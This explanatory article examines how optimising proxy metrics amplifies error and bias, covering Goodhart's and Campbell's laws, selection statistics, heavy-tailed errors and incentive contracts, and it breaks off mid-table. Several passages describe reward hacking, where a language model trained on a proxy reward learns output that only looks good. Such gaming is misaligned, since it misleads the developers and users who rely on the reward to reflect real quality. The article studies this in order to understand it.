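# How Optimising a Proxy Metric Amplifies Biases and Distorts Measured Outcomes

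## Proxy metrics, optimisation and two kinds of bias

A proxy metric is a measurable quantity that people use in place of a goal they cannot easily measure. Education ministries judge schools by test scores, and AI companies train chatbots on ratings from human reviewers, because learning and helpfulness are hard to measure directly. Such metrics are common and often useful. But once an institution selects or rewards people by a metric, the score can rise without progress towards the goal, and small measurement errors can grow into large errors in the decisions based on it. Optimising the metric can also strengthen the biases of the people who do the measuring.

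### Goal, proxy and error

Take a school that its ministry judges by test scores. The goal, meaning what the people using the measure actually want, is learning. The proxy is the score. Proxy error is the difference between the two for a given case: a pupil who knows the material but slept badly scores too low, and one who guessed well scores too high. In symbols,

M = G + E,

where M is the proxy, G the goal and E the error. The sum only makes sense if score and learning share a scale, and learning has no natural units, so it helps to think of G as the score the pupil would get on an ideal test, with unlimited questions on everything the school should teach.

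In *Building less-flawed metrics*, Manheim (2023) lists several things people want from education, including fitness for the job market, intellectual curiosity, satisfaction with life and informed citizens. Because these aims are, as Manheim observes, hard to measure and often in conflict, no single number could track all of them.

Real tests fall short of the ideal one partly because time and money are limited, as *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* points out. A standardised test can include only so many questions, and a measure that people need this summer cannot include an outcome that takes twenty years to appear. Public examinations also cover only some of the aims of education, as Cresswell notes in *The Role of Public Examinations in Defining and Monitoring Standards*, yet governments use the results in school performance tables.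 The error therefore comes partly from chance (which questions happened to come up) and partly from design (what the test leaves out).

### Why people use proxies at all

Despite these problems, a ministry often does better to measure a school's performance than to send someone to look at it. Manheim's 2016 Ribbonfarm essay, *Goodhart's Law and Why Measurement is Hard*, explains why. Measurement checks intuition, which is fallible, and replaces trust, which people often misplace. A parent with the test results need not take the head teacher's word for how well the school is doing. Measurement also makes it possible to manage systems that have grown too complex for anyone to understand as a whole.

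The essay describes some limits to its argument. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman found that people decide better in many settings once they move past their first impressions, but Gary Klein, who studied firefighters, found that experienced people decided extremely well without any metrics. The two now agree that raw intuition works better in some domains. Trust is also still necessary when the person with the most to gain from a metric collects the data. The essay gives no figures for its broadest claim, that the world has on the whole improved wherever metrics have spread. Still, it is fair to compare a flawed metric, as the essay does, with the unaided judgement it replaced, because that judgement had biases too.

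### Reading a measure and rewarding it

Optimisation pressure is how hard an institution selects, rewards or trains people or machines to raise the proxy. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, model it as a threshold. A "regulator", their word for whoever uses the measure, accepts only the cases that score at or above the threshold, so raising it increases the pressure. For example, a ministry applies more pressure by giving extra money only to the top 1% of schools than by giving it to all but the bottom 10%. Larger bonuses and longer training also add pressure.

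Manheim and Garrabrant reserve the word "metric" for a measure that someone uses to make decisions, so whether a test is a metric depends on how it is used. A researcher who reads anonymous scores to find out which reading scheme works better gives teachers no reason to do anything differently. If the ministry ties the school's budget to those scores, it is using them to influence the school, and it needs to know more about them than the researcher did. Scores can predict learning as long as the two are correlated, but steering a school by its scores requires knowing why they are correlated, since an action that raises scores may leave learning unchanged. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a study of AI risk with a general treatment of proxies, states formally that a positive correlation between proxy and target does not establish that the policy with the highest expected proxy also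 has the highest expected target.

AI developers face the same gap. They cannot observe the objective they want, so they train models on a proxy reward built from human annotations, labels from other AI models or automatic checks, as the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes. Early in training, a high reward goes with real quality. Later, the model can reach kinds of output where the reward no longer tracks quality, and it learns to produce output that only looks good. Researchers call this reward hacking.

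### What Campbell and Goodhart claimed

Two academics gave the problem its best-known statements in the 1970s. Donald Campbell, an American psychologist, presented a version of *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* at a conference in Visegrád, Hungary, in May 1974, and the paper was published in December 1976. Under Campbell's law, the more people use a quantitative social indicator for decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures" and the more it will tend to damage the process it monitors. In the school, scores therefore become a worse guide to learning, and the teaching also gets worse.

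Campbell gave an example from Texarkana, on the border of Texas and Arkansas, where outside contractors gave extra teaching to children who had fallen behind. The contractors' pay depended on each pupil's gain in test scores, and they taught the answers to particular questions on the final test. Campbell still thought achievement tests might work well where teachers aimed at general competence. He also noted that people in Chicago distrusted the voting figures, despite elaborate safeguards, but trusted the census, which had few. He explained that jobs, money and power had always depended on votes, while until recently nobody had used the census for political decisions. He fairly described this evidence as mostly anecdotal, since the cases show that corruption happens but not how often.

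Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, made the remark now known as Goodhart's law at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in 1975. In the standard wording, which Goodhart (2006) repeats, "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". The regularity he had in mind linked the quantity of money to national income. In the early 1970s central banks began to set targets for money growth, and each tended to choose the monetary aggregate (a way of counting cash and deposits) that had tracked incomes most steadily. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. According to a first-person account by Goodhart, which a blog reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), the breakdown was worst for the aggregates the banks had chosen. In the same account, he describes the law as a humorous, throwaway line based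 on only limited observation.

The comparison is stronger evidence than that modest assessment implies. Some decline was likely even if no bank or borrower reacted to the targets, because the relationship that looks steadiest among several usually looks that way partly by luck. But losing that luck should only bring the chosen aggregate down to the level of the others, not below it.

Campbell was writing about corrupted behaviour and Goodhart about a broken statistical relation. Manheim likewise says that Campbell saw participants exploiting metrics, while Goodhart noticed that economists could no longer draw the old inferences after the rules changed. In the school example, Campbell's problem is that the teacher drills test questions, and Goodhart's is that the ministry statistician's formula for estimating learning from points has stopped working. Drilling breaks the formula, but other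 things can too.

The version of Goodhart's law that most people now quote comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who wrote in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." She adapted it from Keith Hoskin's 1996 chapter on the history of accountability, which gave the law as "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". McIntyre (2000), a Cambridge web page, traces the wording through Goodhart, Hoskin and Strathern. Strathern was writing about the auditing of British universities, and the passage concerns examinations. Extracts in Unintended Consequences' *A New Morality of Attainment (Goodhart's Law)* trace this history to Cambridge in 1792, when a proposal to mark every answer numerically made it possible to rank the candidates. Strathern argued that as high marks became the expectation, they distinguished less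 well between candidates.

The popular version of Goodhart's law is stronger than the claims behind it, since Campbell described a matter of degree and Goodhart described a tendency. The economics writer Noah Smith, quoted in *Unintended Consequences*, finds even Goodhart's wording too strong. Populations that wash their hands more have less communicable disease, and this still holds after governments have promoted handwashing through laws and school lessons. The likely reason is that handwashing prevents infection, so a genuine increase in it also reduces disease. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* likewise cautions that not every proxy becomes harmful and that stronger optimisation does not always hurt the target. Goodhart's law is best read as a warning about what can happen, and how much goes wrong depends on the measure and on what people can do to change it.

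### Statistical bias and cognitive bias

The word "bias" has two easily confused meanings here. Statistical bias is error that leans in one direction instead of averaging out. If some pupils sleep badly before a test and others guess well, the errors in their scores roughly cancel across a large school. But if a mathematics test is in English and a fifth of the pupils are still learning English, it will understate those pupils' knowledge of mathematics every year, however many pupils take it.

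Cognitive bias is a systematic tendency in human judgement that leads away from accuracy or from the judge's own aims. For example, a school inspector may warm to the head teacher in the first five minutes and then read every ambiguous lesson kindly. Cognitive bias can cause statistical bias wherever human judgement supplies the data. If many inspectors favour confident head teachers and the ministry feeds their marks into a rating, the rating becomes statistically biased, and software that learns from it can reproduce that bias without any psychology of its own. Bias amplification occurs only when the decisions or outputs are more biased than the data or judgements that went in.

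Optimisation can cause that increase by selecting on error. A school reaches the top of the table partly through good teaching and partly through luck, so the top schools are luckier on average than the rest. Even if errors average zero across all schools, they are positive on average among the top schools, by an amount that depends on the arithmetic of selection. The effect can be harsher when the errors are already biased. If a test takes a few points off schools with many English learners, their average rank hardly changes, but they may win almost none of the prizes given to the top 1% of schools.

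Optimising a proxy can also lead people to change their behaviour in response to the measure. Teachers may move hours from subjects outside the test to subjects inside it, a problem economists study as multitask incentives. They may also game the test, which means raising scores in ways that do not serve the goal, whether or not they break a rule. Manheim's 2016 essay gives the example of a teacher who tells pupils to plug each multiple-choice answer into the equation until one fits, so that they never need to know how to solve it. The scores then overstate learning, most of all in the schools that game the test most.

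The remaining route is a change in how people who use the metric think about it. A head teacher who began by treating scores as a sign of learning may come to treat them as learning itself, a substitution called surrogation. In a similar example from the IBM Center for The Business of Government (2019), employees come to think that the strategy is to maximise customer survey scores.

### Four variants of Goodhart's law

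Manheim and Garrabrant instead classify the failures by what breaks the statistical relation between proxy and goal. AI safety researchers now often refer to their classification.

- Regressional: selecting for the proxy also selects for its error. Height helps in basketball, but a random seven-footer would probably not play as well as the best player, whom MIRI's *New paper* (2018), an announcement from an AI safety institute, puts at only 6'3".
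- Extremal: at extreme values of the proxy the usual relation no longer holds. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8'11", needed leg braces to walk.
- Causal: the person in charge acts on the system in a way that moves the proxy without the goal. A lecturer who marks everyone up in the introductory course does not prepare them for the next one.
- Adversarial: other people with aims of their own exploit the measure. In a story from colonial India, which Manheim and Garrabrant call only supposedly historical, the British paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money.

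The categories overlap in practice, and the same act can fall into different categories depending on how the metric is used. A teacher altering grades is a causal case if the teacher uses the grades as their own measure, but an adversarial case if the ministry uses them to judge the teacher. Surrogation has no category of its own because the scheme classifies the relation between proxy and goal, not people's beliefs about that relation.

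The regressional variant is the hardest to avoid. A better test can reduce extremal failures, and honest staff can prevent many adversarial ones, but any imperfect measure contains some error. Manheim and Garrabrant conclude that selecting on such a measure must make the proxy diverge from the goal at the top of the range, even if no teacher or pupil changes their behaviour.

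## Mathematics of selection: how a small error grows

If a ministry gives a prize to the highest-scoring of 100 schools, the winner's score will overstate how much its pupils have learned, even if no teacher has heard of the prize and so nobody drills test questions or moves hours between subjects. The sum M = G + E is enough to work out by how much.

### Picking the best of 100

This example assumes that learning and error are independent and that each follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Independence means that knowing how much a school's pupils have learned does not help predict its error. Because the variances of independent quantities add, scores have variance 2 and standard deviation √2, or about 1.41. Half the variance in scores is therefore error. A test with this much error would be poor, but equal variances keep the arithmetic simple.

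The expected value of the largest of n draws from a standard normal distribution is

e(n) = ∫ x · n · φ(x) · Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ dx,

where φ(x) is the height of the bell curve at x and Φ(x) is the chance that a draw falls below x. Any of the n draws could be the largest, and the other n − 1 must all fall below it. For n = 100 the integral comes to 2.51, so the winning school's expected score is 1.41 × 2.51, or about 3.55.

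Only part of that is learning. For normal quantities, the expected goal at a score of m is

E[G | M = m] = m × Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(E)),

and with equal variances the fraction is one half. The winner's expected learning is therefore 1.77, and the score overstates it twofold. The prize has still gone to a good school. A school picked at random would average 0, and if the ministry could see learning directly, the best of the 100 would average 2.51.

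Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. In their simplest example, three options are each worth exactly zero, and each has an unbiased estimate whose error has a standard deviation of 1. On average, the option with the highest estimate is worth 0.85 less than estimated. This bias comes entirely from selecting the highest estimate. With 30 options, the gap is about 2, according to a textbook passage by Russell and Norvig quoted in the blog post *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* (2011).

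The curse weakens when one option is clearly better than the rest, because luck then has less to do with which one is chosen. It weakens more slowly than the original paper reported, and Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected the figures after a reader found an error in their simulation. When the true values of the three options are one standard deviation apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54 (originally reported as 0.22), even though the decision-maker picks the right option 73% of the time. At two standard deviations, it is 0.21 (originally 0.05).

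Multiplying each score by the fraction in the formula above removes the exaggeration, provided the ministry knows the two variances. Smith and Winkler used a hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which combines each estimate with what is known about the options as a group. An article published a year later did the same, according to a co-author's blog post, *The optimizer's curse* (2026). If every school's error has the same variance, the correction pulls all the scores towards the average without changing their ranking. If the variances differ, it can change which school ranks first. For example, a small school with a score of 4 and an error variance of 4 has an expected learning of 0.8, while a large school with a score of 2 and an error variance of 0.25 has an expected learning of 1.6.

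Selection gets stronger as the ministry chooses from more schools. *Optimization*, a reference page on the forum LessWrong, measures the strength of selection in bits, as the base-two logarithm of the number of random tries needed to do as well. Choosing the best of 100 is 6.6 bits of selection, and choosing the best of a million is 19.9.

| Schools to choose from | Bits | Winner's expected score | Winner's expected learning |
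|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.3 | 2.18 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 6.6 | 3.55 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 4.58 | 2.29 |
| 10,000 | 13.3 | 5.45 | 2.72 |
| 1,000,000 | 19.9 | 6.88 | 3.44 |

Selecting from more schools keeps raising the winner's learning, but by smaller amounts. Going from 10 schools to 100 adds 0.68, while going from 1,000 to 10,000 adds only 0.43. The gap between the winner's score and its learning keeps widening.

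### A half-point advantage

The error so far has not favoured any particular schools, but a test could also favour one group, perhaps because its questions happen to match that group's textbook. If the schools are split into two groups of equal size with the same distribution of learning, and the test adds 0.5 to every score in one group, scores in that group have mean 0.5, scores in the other have mean 0, and both have a standard deviation of 1.41.

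The top 1% are those who score above 3.59, the threshold at which the two groups' pass rates average 1%. This threshold is (3.59 − 0.5) / 1.41 = 2.19 standard deviations above the favoured group's mean and 3.59 / 1.41 = 2.54 above the other group's. A normal table gives pass rates of 1.44% and 0.56%, so the favoured group makes up 1.44 / (1.44 + 0.56), or 72%, of the top 1%. The other rows are calculated in the same way.

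| Who is selected | Threshold | Pass rate, favoured group | Pass rate, other group | Favoured group's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above the midpoint | 0.25 | 57% | 43% | 57% |
| Top 1% | 3.59 | 1.44% | 0.56% | 72% |
| Top 0.1% | 4.69 | 0.154% | 0.046% | 77% |

The test's bias is half a point in every row, and only the cutoff rises. This is bias amplification in the strict sense, because the decisions become more lopsided than the scores behind them. It results from the shape of the bell curve. At a score of m, schools from the favoured group outnumber the others by a factor of exp((0.5m − 0.125) / 2), which is 1 at the midpoint between the two groups' averages, 2.3 at the threshold for the top 1% and 3.0 at the threshold for the top 0.1%. With normal errors, this factor grows without limit as m increases.

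The ministry also gets less learning for its money. Among the top 1%, winners from the favoured group average 1.8 on learning, while winners from the other group average 2.0 because they had to reach the same cutoff without help.

If the ministry knew about the half point, it could subtract it, and the two groups would win equally often. But it can't detect the half point from the scores alone, because the scores would be distributed the same way if the test were fair and one group really had learned half a point more. The ministry would need other evidence about learning to tell the two situations apart.

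In *Optimization Amplifies*, Garrabrant (2018) argues that this sensitivity to small differences is general. A single draw from a standard normal distribution exceeds 4 about 0.003% of the time (his figure of 0.006% also counts draws below −4), yet the largest of a million draws exceeds 4 almost every time. He also considers selecting, from ten random numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the one furthest from 0.499. The result will be near 0 or near 1, with a 51% chance of being at the upper end. Selecting the number furthest from 0.501 instead lowers that chance to 49%. With 10,000 numbers, the first rule almost always gives a result near 1 and the second almost always gives one near 0. Testing under weak selection would therefore give little warning of how much this 0.002 difference matters under strong selection.

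### Why the tails matter

The tables above depend on the errors being normally distributed. In a normal distribution, extreme values become rare very quickly, so its tails are thin. Some other distributions have heavy tails, where extreme values become rare more slowly. Under a power law, for example, doubling the size of an error might divide its probability by eight, however large the error already is.

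A good school with learning 1 needs slightly less luck to clear a threshold than a poor school with learning 0. How much more likely the good school is to clear it depends on how quickly larger amounts of luck become rarer.

| Type of error | Threshold 5 | Threshold 10 | Threshold 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | 110 times | 15,000 times | about 10⁴³ times |
| Exponential, mean 1 | 2.7 times | 2.7 times | 2.7 times |
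| Power law, probability falling as 1/x³ | 2.0 times | 1.4 times | 1.03 times |

With normal errors, a very high score is strong evidence of learning. With power-law errors, it is almost no evidence, because a school that needs an error of 99 to reach that score is about as likely to get it as a school that needs an error of 100. A point of unfair advantage raises a score as much as a point of learning does, so the tails affect group bias in the same way. As the threshold rises, thin tails magnify the effect of the half-point advantage, while heavy tails eventually make both that effect and the benefit of selection negligible.

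El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove versions of these results in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*. They model the proxy as the goal plus an error and, in most of the paper, assume that the goal and the error are independent. They then select the top fraction of cases by proxy and track how the average goal and the correlation between proxy and goal change among the selected cases as that fraction shrinks towards zero.

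- Normal goal and normal error: the correlation among the survivors falls to zero, but extremely slowly, and the goal keeps rising.
- Goal spread evenly between 0 and 1, exponential error: the goal rises to a plateau and stays there. Further selection is useless but harmless.
- Goal spread evenly between 0 and 1, power-law error: the goal rises, then falls sharply, and ends at the average for cases picked at random. On the way down, proxy and goal are negatively correlated among the survivors.
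- Power laws for both: the outcome depends on which tail is heavier. If the goal's tail is heavier, the correlation climbs towards 1, because the extreme scores mostly belong to cases that really are extreme. If the error's tail is heavier, the correlation turns negative.

Suppose a proxy has an overall correlation of 0.99 with the goal. If the errors are normal, the paper's approximation implies that selection stays safe until it picks roughly one case in 50 billion. If the goal is bounded and the errors follow a power law, El-Mhamdi and Hoang's rule of thumb is to go no further than the top 14%, and picking the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. A high correlation is therefore little reassurance by itself. Even in the power-law case, though, the ministry ends up no worse off than if it had chosen schools at random, but it gains less than it would have by selecting less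 strictly.

These results describe the limit as selection gets ever stricter, and the harm can appear only when selection is already extreme. In one of their examples, where goal and error both follow power laws and the error is small, the correlation turns negative only when about one case in four million is selected. They have no proof for log-normal errors, another common heavy-tailed type. Their numerical results for these errors show the goal rising, falling and then rising again as selection gets stricter, but they warn that the computation may be unreliable.

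### Errors that depend on the goal

Independence between a school's true quality and the error in its score is a strong assumption. If failing schools keep chaotic records, the errors in their scores will vary more than those in good schools' scores, and selecting the highest scores will then tend to pick failing schools.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the goal, but has a heavier tail where the goal is worse. As selection on the proxy gets stricter, the average value of the goal among those selected falls without limit. A statistician who checked only the mean and variance of the errors in each band of schools would not detect the problem.

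Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, study dependence more systematically and find that it does little damage when goal and error are jointly normal. If the goal varies more than the error, the expected goal rises in proportion to the threshold, whatever the correlation between goal and error. They call this case "benign" because the goal keeps improving even as the correlation between proxy and goal among those selected falls to zero. In the example of the 100 schools, score and learning have a correlation of 0.71 overall and about 0.30 within the top 1%, but those schools still average 1.9 on learning. An official who looked only at the prizewinners might wrongly conclude that the test had stopped identifying schools with high learning.

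Their heavy-tailed example ends differently. The goal is never negative and is exponentially distributed, while the error follows a power law and tends to be largest where the goal is smallest. Selecting on the proxy then drives the goal to zero, its lowest possible value. Oddly, it gets there faster when the error's tail is lighter. If the density of the errors falls as 1/x³, doubling the threshold divides the expected goal by four, and if it falls as 1/x⁵, by sixteen. Among independent errors a heavier tail is the danger sign, so this example shows that the way goal and error are linked can matter as much as the tail. (The two papers use the word "strong" differently. In 2024 it meant that over-optimising the proxy harms the goal, and in 2025 that the goal falls to its minimum.)

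### Heavy-tailed rewards in AI training

In best-of-n sampling, an AI developer has a language model write n replies and keeps the one that scores highest on a reward model, a second model trained to predict which outputs human raters prefer. Training against the reward model also favours high-scoring replies, but does so by changing the language model itself. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model, measured by KL divergence, which compares the probabilities that the trained and original models assign to each output. For best-of-n sampling with no tied rewards, the divergence from the original model is ln(n) − (n − 1)/n, or about 3.6 for the best of 100.

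*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that the KL penalty need not protect the goal if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed. Suppose the original model produces an output with a mistaken reward of a million once in a trillion replies. A new model that produces such outputs once in 10,000 replies gains 100 points of average reward and leaves the other 99.99% of replies unchanged. Its KL divergence from the original is only about 0.002. With heavy enough tails, average reward can rise without limit while the divergence approaches zero and real quality stays at its original level. The proof does not require the error to be independent of quality, but it shows only that such models exist. Kwa and colleagues think ordinary training would more likely increase both reward and divergence, which leaves room for real improvement.

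Kwa and colleagues also prove that loosening the penalty raises quality without limit if error and quality are independent and light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit. This result also depends on independence. In their counterexample, quality is normal, and the error is normal with mean zero when quality lies between −1 and 1 and is exactly zero otherwise. Very high scores then come almost entirely from replies in that middle band. Kwa and colleagues give the limiting quality as 0, but it should be 1, because replies at the top of the band need the smallest error to reach a given score. With either value, quality no longer grows without limit.

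To test which case real reward models fall into, Kwa and colleagues sampled tens of thousands of token sequences (strings of word fragments) and scored them with two open reward models. The rewards looked mostly light-tailed, and a search for unusually high-scoring strings found nothing extreme enough to cause the catastrophe. This is indirect evidence, because they could observe the rewards but not the errors, and could search only a tiny fraction of possible strings. Other researchers have measured real quality falling as optimisation of a reward model continues. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors depend on quality.

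### What the proxy leaves out

A proxy with no noise can still mislead if it leaves something out. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about several attributes of the world and a machine whose objective includes only some of them. The machine measures those perfectly. But all the attributes draw on shared resources, so beyond some point the machine can raise one only by lowering another.

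Their example is a platform that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and total value is the sum of the four. Users' attention is finite, so in the model the squares of the four numbers can add up to no more than 100. Suppose that revenue and engagement start at 1 each, diversity and well-being start at 7 each, and none can go below zero. Total value is 16. The designers set the machine to maximise revenue plus engagement. If it shifts resources evenly, all four attributes reach 5 and total value peaks at 20. The machine continues because its own objective is still rising, and it stops when revenue and engagement are at 7.07 and the other two are at zero. Total value is then 14.1, lower than at the start.

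In M = G + E, the error E is here minus the sum of diversity and well-being, the parts of the goal that the metric neglects. The error grows by exactly the amount that this sum shrinks, so goal and error are dependent by construction.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the machine settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. That is harmless if the lowest value is tolerable. Two further conditions guarantee harm. First, pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or bad, which holds, for instance, when each attribute has diminishing value relative to the resources it uses. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. Then, for any level of welfare, there is a minimum for that attribute low enough that optimisation ends below that level. This holds whichever attributes the designers include,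 as long as they omit at least one, and whatever algorithm the machine uses.

Optimising an incomplete proxy does no harm if the machine can hold the omitted attributes constant, because every gain in the proxy is then a gain in total value. It also does no harm while the machine can still improve what it measures without making anything else worse. An incomplete proxy can therefore work well for years and then begin to do damage when those improvements run out, even if the proxy and the people using it stay the same.

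### Crude proxies and strong optimisers

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) measures, in bits, how much information about what the designer wants a proxy must contain to be safe. The paper considers an agent that knows its environment perfectly and picks the plan that scores highest on a fixed proxy, which rates outcomes rather than the actions that lead to them. It compares this agent with one that acts without any information, such as a robot with an untrained controller, which mostly falls over and so achieves nothing but does little harm. The paper defines catastrophe as doing worse than a safety threshold set no higher than the uninformed agent's performance.

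Avoiding catastrophe provably takes at least D / p bits, where p is a capable agent's best chance of bringing about any particular outcome, averaged over possible environments, and D grows as good outcomes become rarer. The division by p reflects the need for contingency plans. If the agent can reach only one outcome in a million, the proxy has to identify about a million safe outcomes before one of them is likely to be within reach.

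The size of the bound depends on the numbers that go into it. Outcomes are worth between −1 and 1. If the safety threshold is 0.5, an agent that optimises an unrelated objective achieves about 0.01 (with an allowance for spread), and p is one in a million, then the bound is about 2.3 million bits, or less than 300 kilobytes. Marklund and colleagues reach a prohibitive figure by supposing that a single outcome might take terabytes to specify, as the complete future record of a software system would. They also assume that the value of one outcome carries no information about the value of any other. Real preferences are more regular, since someone who objects to one blackout will object to most blackouts. An extension of the theorem allows for clusters of outcomes with equal value, but still treats different clusters as unrelated.

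The same paper also proves a more hopeful theorem, which Marklund and colleagues call Goldilocks' Law. However few bits the designer can supply, they are enough to specify some proxy that does better than acting without information, provided it is optimised only to a suitable, limited degree. The theorem requires finite sets of plans and outcomes, and some difference in value among the plans that look equally good beforehand. A crude proxy can therefore improve outcomes under weak optimisation and ruin them under strong optimisation. El-Mhamdi and Hoang found the same rise and fall with heavy-tailed errors, using a different argument. But the proof shows only that a suitable proxy and limit exist, not how to find them, and a badly chosen crude proxy could do harm from the start.

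### Which case does the world present?

Each theorem assumes a distribution of errors or a set of trade-offs, so the theorems cannot show whether a particular proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, or larger where the goal is worse. Finding out means comparing the proxy with the goal in the most extreme cases, which are rare, and people use a proxy in the first place because they cannot easily measure the goal. Careful inspections of a thousand schools would give a good estimate of the overall correlation between score and learning, but only about ten of those schools would be in the top 1%.

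El-Mhamdi and Hoang suspect that heavy tails are likely where an algorithm changes the environment it operates in. They simulated a recommender system whose users gradually come to like whatever they are shown. The test used to choose the system modelled users' true tastes correctly but underestimated how quickly those tastes would drift. Across 100,000 candidate versions, test results and real results had a correlation of 0.8. The version with the best test result scored 986 in real use, while the best available version scored 56,539. The example shows that a test can correlate well with real results and still select a version far worse than the best one available. El-Mhamdi and Hoang chose the parameters themselves, and they say that this simple example should not count as compelling evidence about practice.

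Real scores are also bounded, unlike those in many of the mathematical models. A test marked out of 100 cannot contain an error of 1,000, so results about what happens as the threshold goes to infinity describe, at most, a trend over the range the test covers. The selection models also keep the distribution of errors fixed as the threshold moves, but the errors will change once teachers learn about the prize.

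## Economic models of people who respond to a measure

In his economics Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) recalls learning in his first job that people adapt to how a measure will be used. A Finnish conglomerate sent him to collect data from its factories for a computer model that would advise top management where to invest. The factory staff wanted to know which numbers would get their own plans funded, and after some months he recommended giving up on the model.

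Economists describe such situations with a principal, who wants something done, and an agent, who does it partly out of the principal's sight. In the simplest version, the agent has one task, and a bonus for measured output makes the agent work harder. The bonus's main drawback is that it makes the agent's pay depend partly on luck. Under this model bonuses should be common, but most employees receive fixed pay.

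### Two tasks and one bonus

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) explains the puzzle by noting that most jobs involve several tasks and employers can measure only some of them. One example is the debate over paying teachers by test results. Critics feared that teachers would stop encouraging curiosity, creative thinking and good writing to teach the basic skills tested.

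Suppose a teacher on a fixed salary willingly spends ten hours a week preparing lessons and does not mind how those hours are split between basic skills, which a test covers, and writing, which it does not. Pupils need both, so let the value of their education be the hours spent on one multiplied by the hours spent on the other. The head teacher can ask for five hours of each, which gives a value of 5 × 5 = 25. Now the ministry adds a bonus for test results. An hour takes the same effort on either task, but basic skills now pay more, so the teacher spends all ten hours on them, even if the bonus is only one cent. The test result doubles from 5 to 10, while the value of the education falls to 10 × 0 = 0.

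Holmstrom and Milgrom prove the result for a contractor renovating a house. The owner can measure whether the work finishes on time but not courtesy or attention to detail. If the unmeasured part of the work is essential, the best contract contains no bonus for punctuality, even when the contractor does not mind risk. They suggest that this is why home renovation contracts rarely reward timely completion, although delays are frequent and disruptive, while commercial construction contracts often do. Commercial buyers find it easier to specify and check quality.

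The collapse to zero depends on the two tasks being perfect substitutes for the teacher. When they compete less directly, some bonus is usually worthwhile. If risk is not a concern, the formula in the paper reduces to

best bonus = B₁ − d × B₂,

where B₁ is the value of an extra hour on the tested task, B₂ is the value of an extra hour on the untested one, and d is the number of untested hours that each extra tested hour displaces. If both values are 1 and each tested hour displaces half an untested hour, the best bonus is 0.5. If it displaces a full hour, the best bonus is zero. But d can also be negative. Pupils who read fluently may be easier to teach to write, and a bonus for reading scores should then be larger than it would be if writing did not matter. The model therefore gives no general verdict on test-based pay, because the answer depends on how the tasks interact.

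Some evidence on how firms pay people fits the theory. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite research finding that electronics firms tended to employ their own salespeople, rather than use independent representatives, when individual sales were hard to measure. They also note that fast-food franchisees paid royalties of at most 10% of sales and kept the rest, while managers of nearly identical company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit bonus on sales or profits. These comparisons show which contracts firms choose, but they are only indirect evidence of how workers would behave under other contracts.

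A bonus can also work much as the one-task model predicts. *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)* (Gibbons, 2001) describes Edward Lazear's study of a firm that installs car windscreens. Output rose after the firm switched from salaries to piece rates, partly because people worked harder and partly because the new scheme attracted and kept faster workers. Gibbons regards this as an exception, since few jobs are so narrow and easy to monitor.

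### The angle between the measure and the goal

A measure can also misdirect effort when tasks do not compete for time. *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, 2002) describes performance measures by their risk and by their distortion, which concerns the actions they encourage. Gibbons gives a compact version of the distortion result that leaves out risk.

Let a = (a₁, a₂) be the effort an agent puts into two activities. The value to the principal is f·a = f₁a₁ + f₂a₂, and the measure is g·a = g₁a₁ + g₂a₂. The effort costs the agent |a|²/2, or half the sum of the squares. With a bonus of b per point of the measure, the agent chooses a to maximise

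b(g·a) − |a|²/2.

The agent raises each effort until the cost of a little more, aᵢ, equals the extra pay, bgᵢ. The chosen effort is therefore a = bg, and the surplus, meaning value minus the cost of effort, is

b(f·g) − b²|g|²/2.

Setting the derivative with respect to b to zero gives the best bonus rate,

b* = f·g / |g|².

At that rate the surplus is (f·g)² / (2|g|²). A principal who could observe value and pay for it directly would get a = f and a surplus of |f|²/2. Dividing the first surplus by the second gives cos²θ, where θ is the angle between f and g.

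If f = (1, 1) and g = (1, 0), both activities matter equally but the measure covers only the first. The best bonus rate is 1, and the agent puts in one unit of the first activity and none of the second. The value is 1 and the cost is 0.5, which leaves a surplus of 0.5. If the measure matched the goal, the agent would put in one unit of each activity, for a value of 2, a cost of 1 and a surplus of 1. The best bonus on the incomplete measure therefore produces half the possible surplus.

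The vector f points towards the mix of activities that serves the goal, and g points towards the mix that raises the measure. When the angle between them is zero, the mixes are the same and no surplus is lost. At 45 degrees, as in the example, half the surplus is lost, and at 60 degrees three quarters is lost. At 90 degrees the effort a bonus induces does nothing for the goal, and at wider angles it harms the goal. The lengths of f and g matter only for setting the bonus rate. For example, if the ministry marks the same test out of 200 instead of 100, it should halve the payment per mark.

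The formula also applies when a measure rewards a worthless activity. Holmström gives the case f = (1, 0) and g = (1, 1), in which the second activity is pure manipulation. For example, the first activity could be teaching and the second drilling old test questions. The angle is again 45 degrees, and the best bonus rate is 0.5.

| Bonus rate | Teaching | Drilling | Score | Value | Cost of effort | Surplus |
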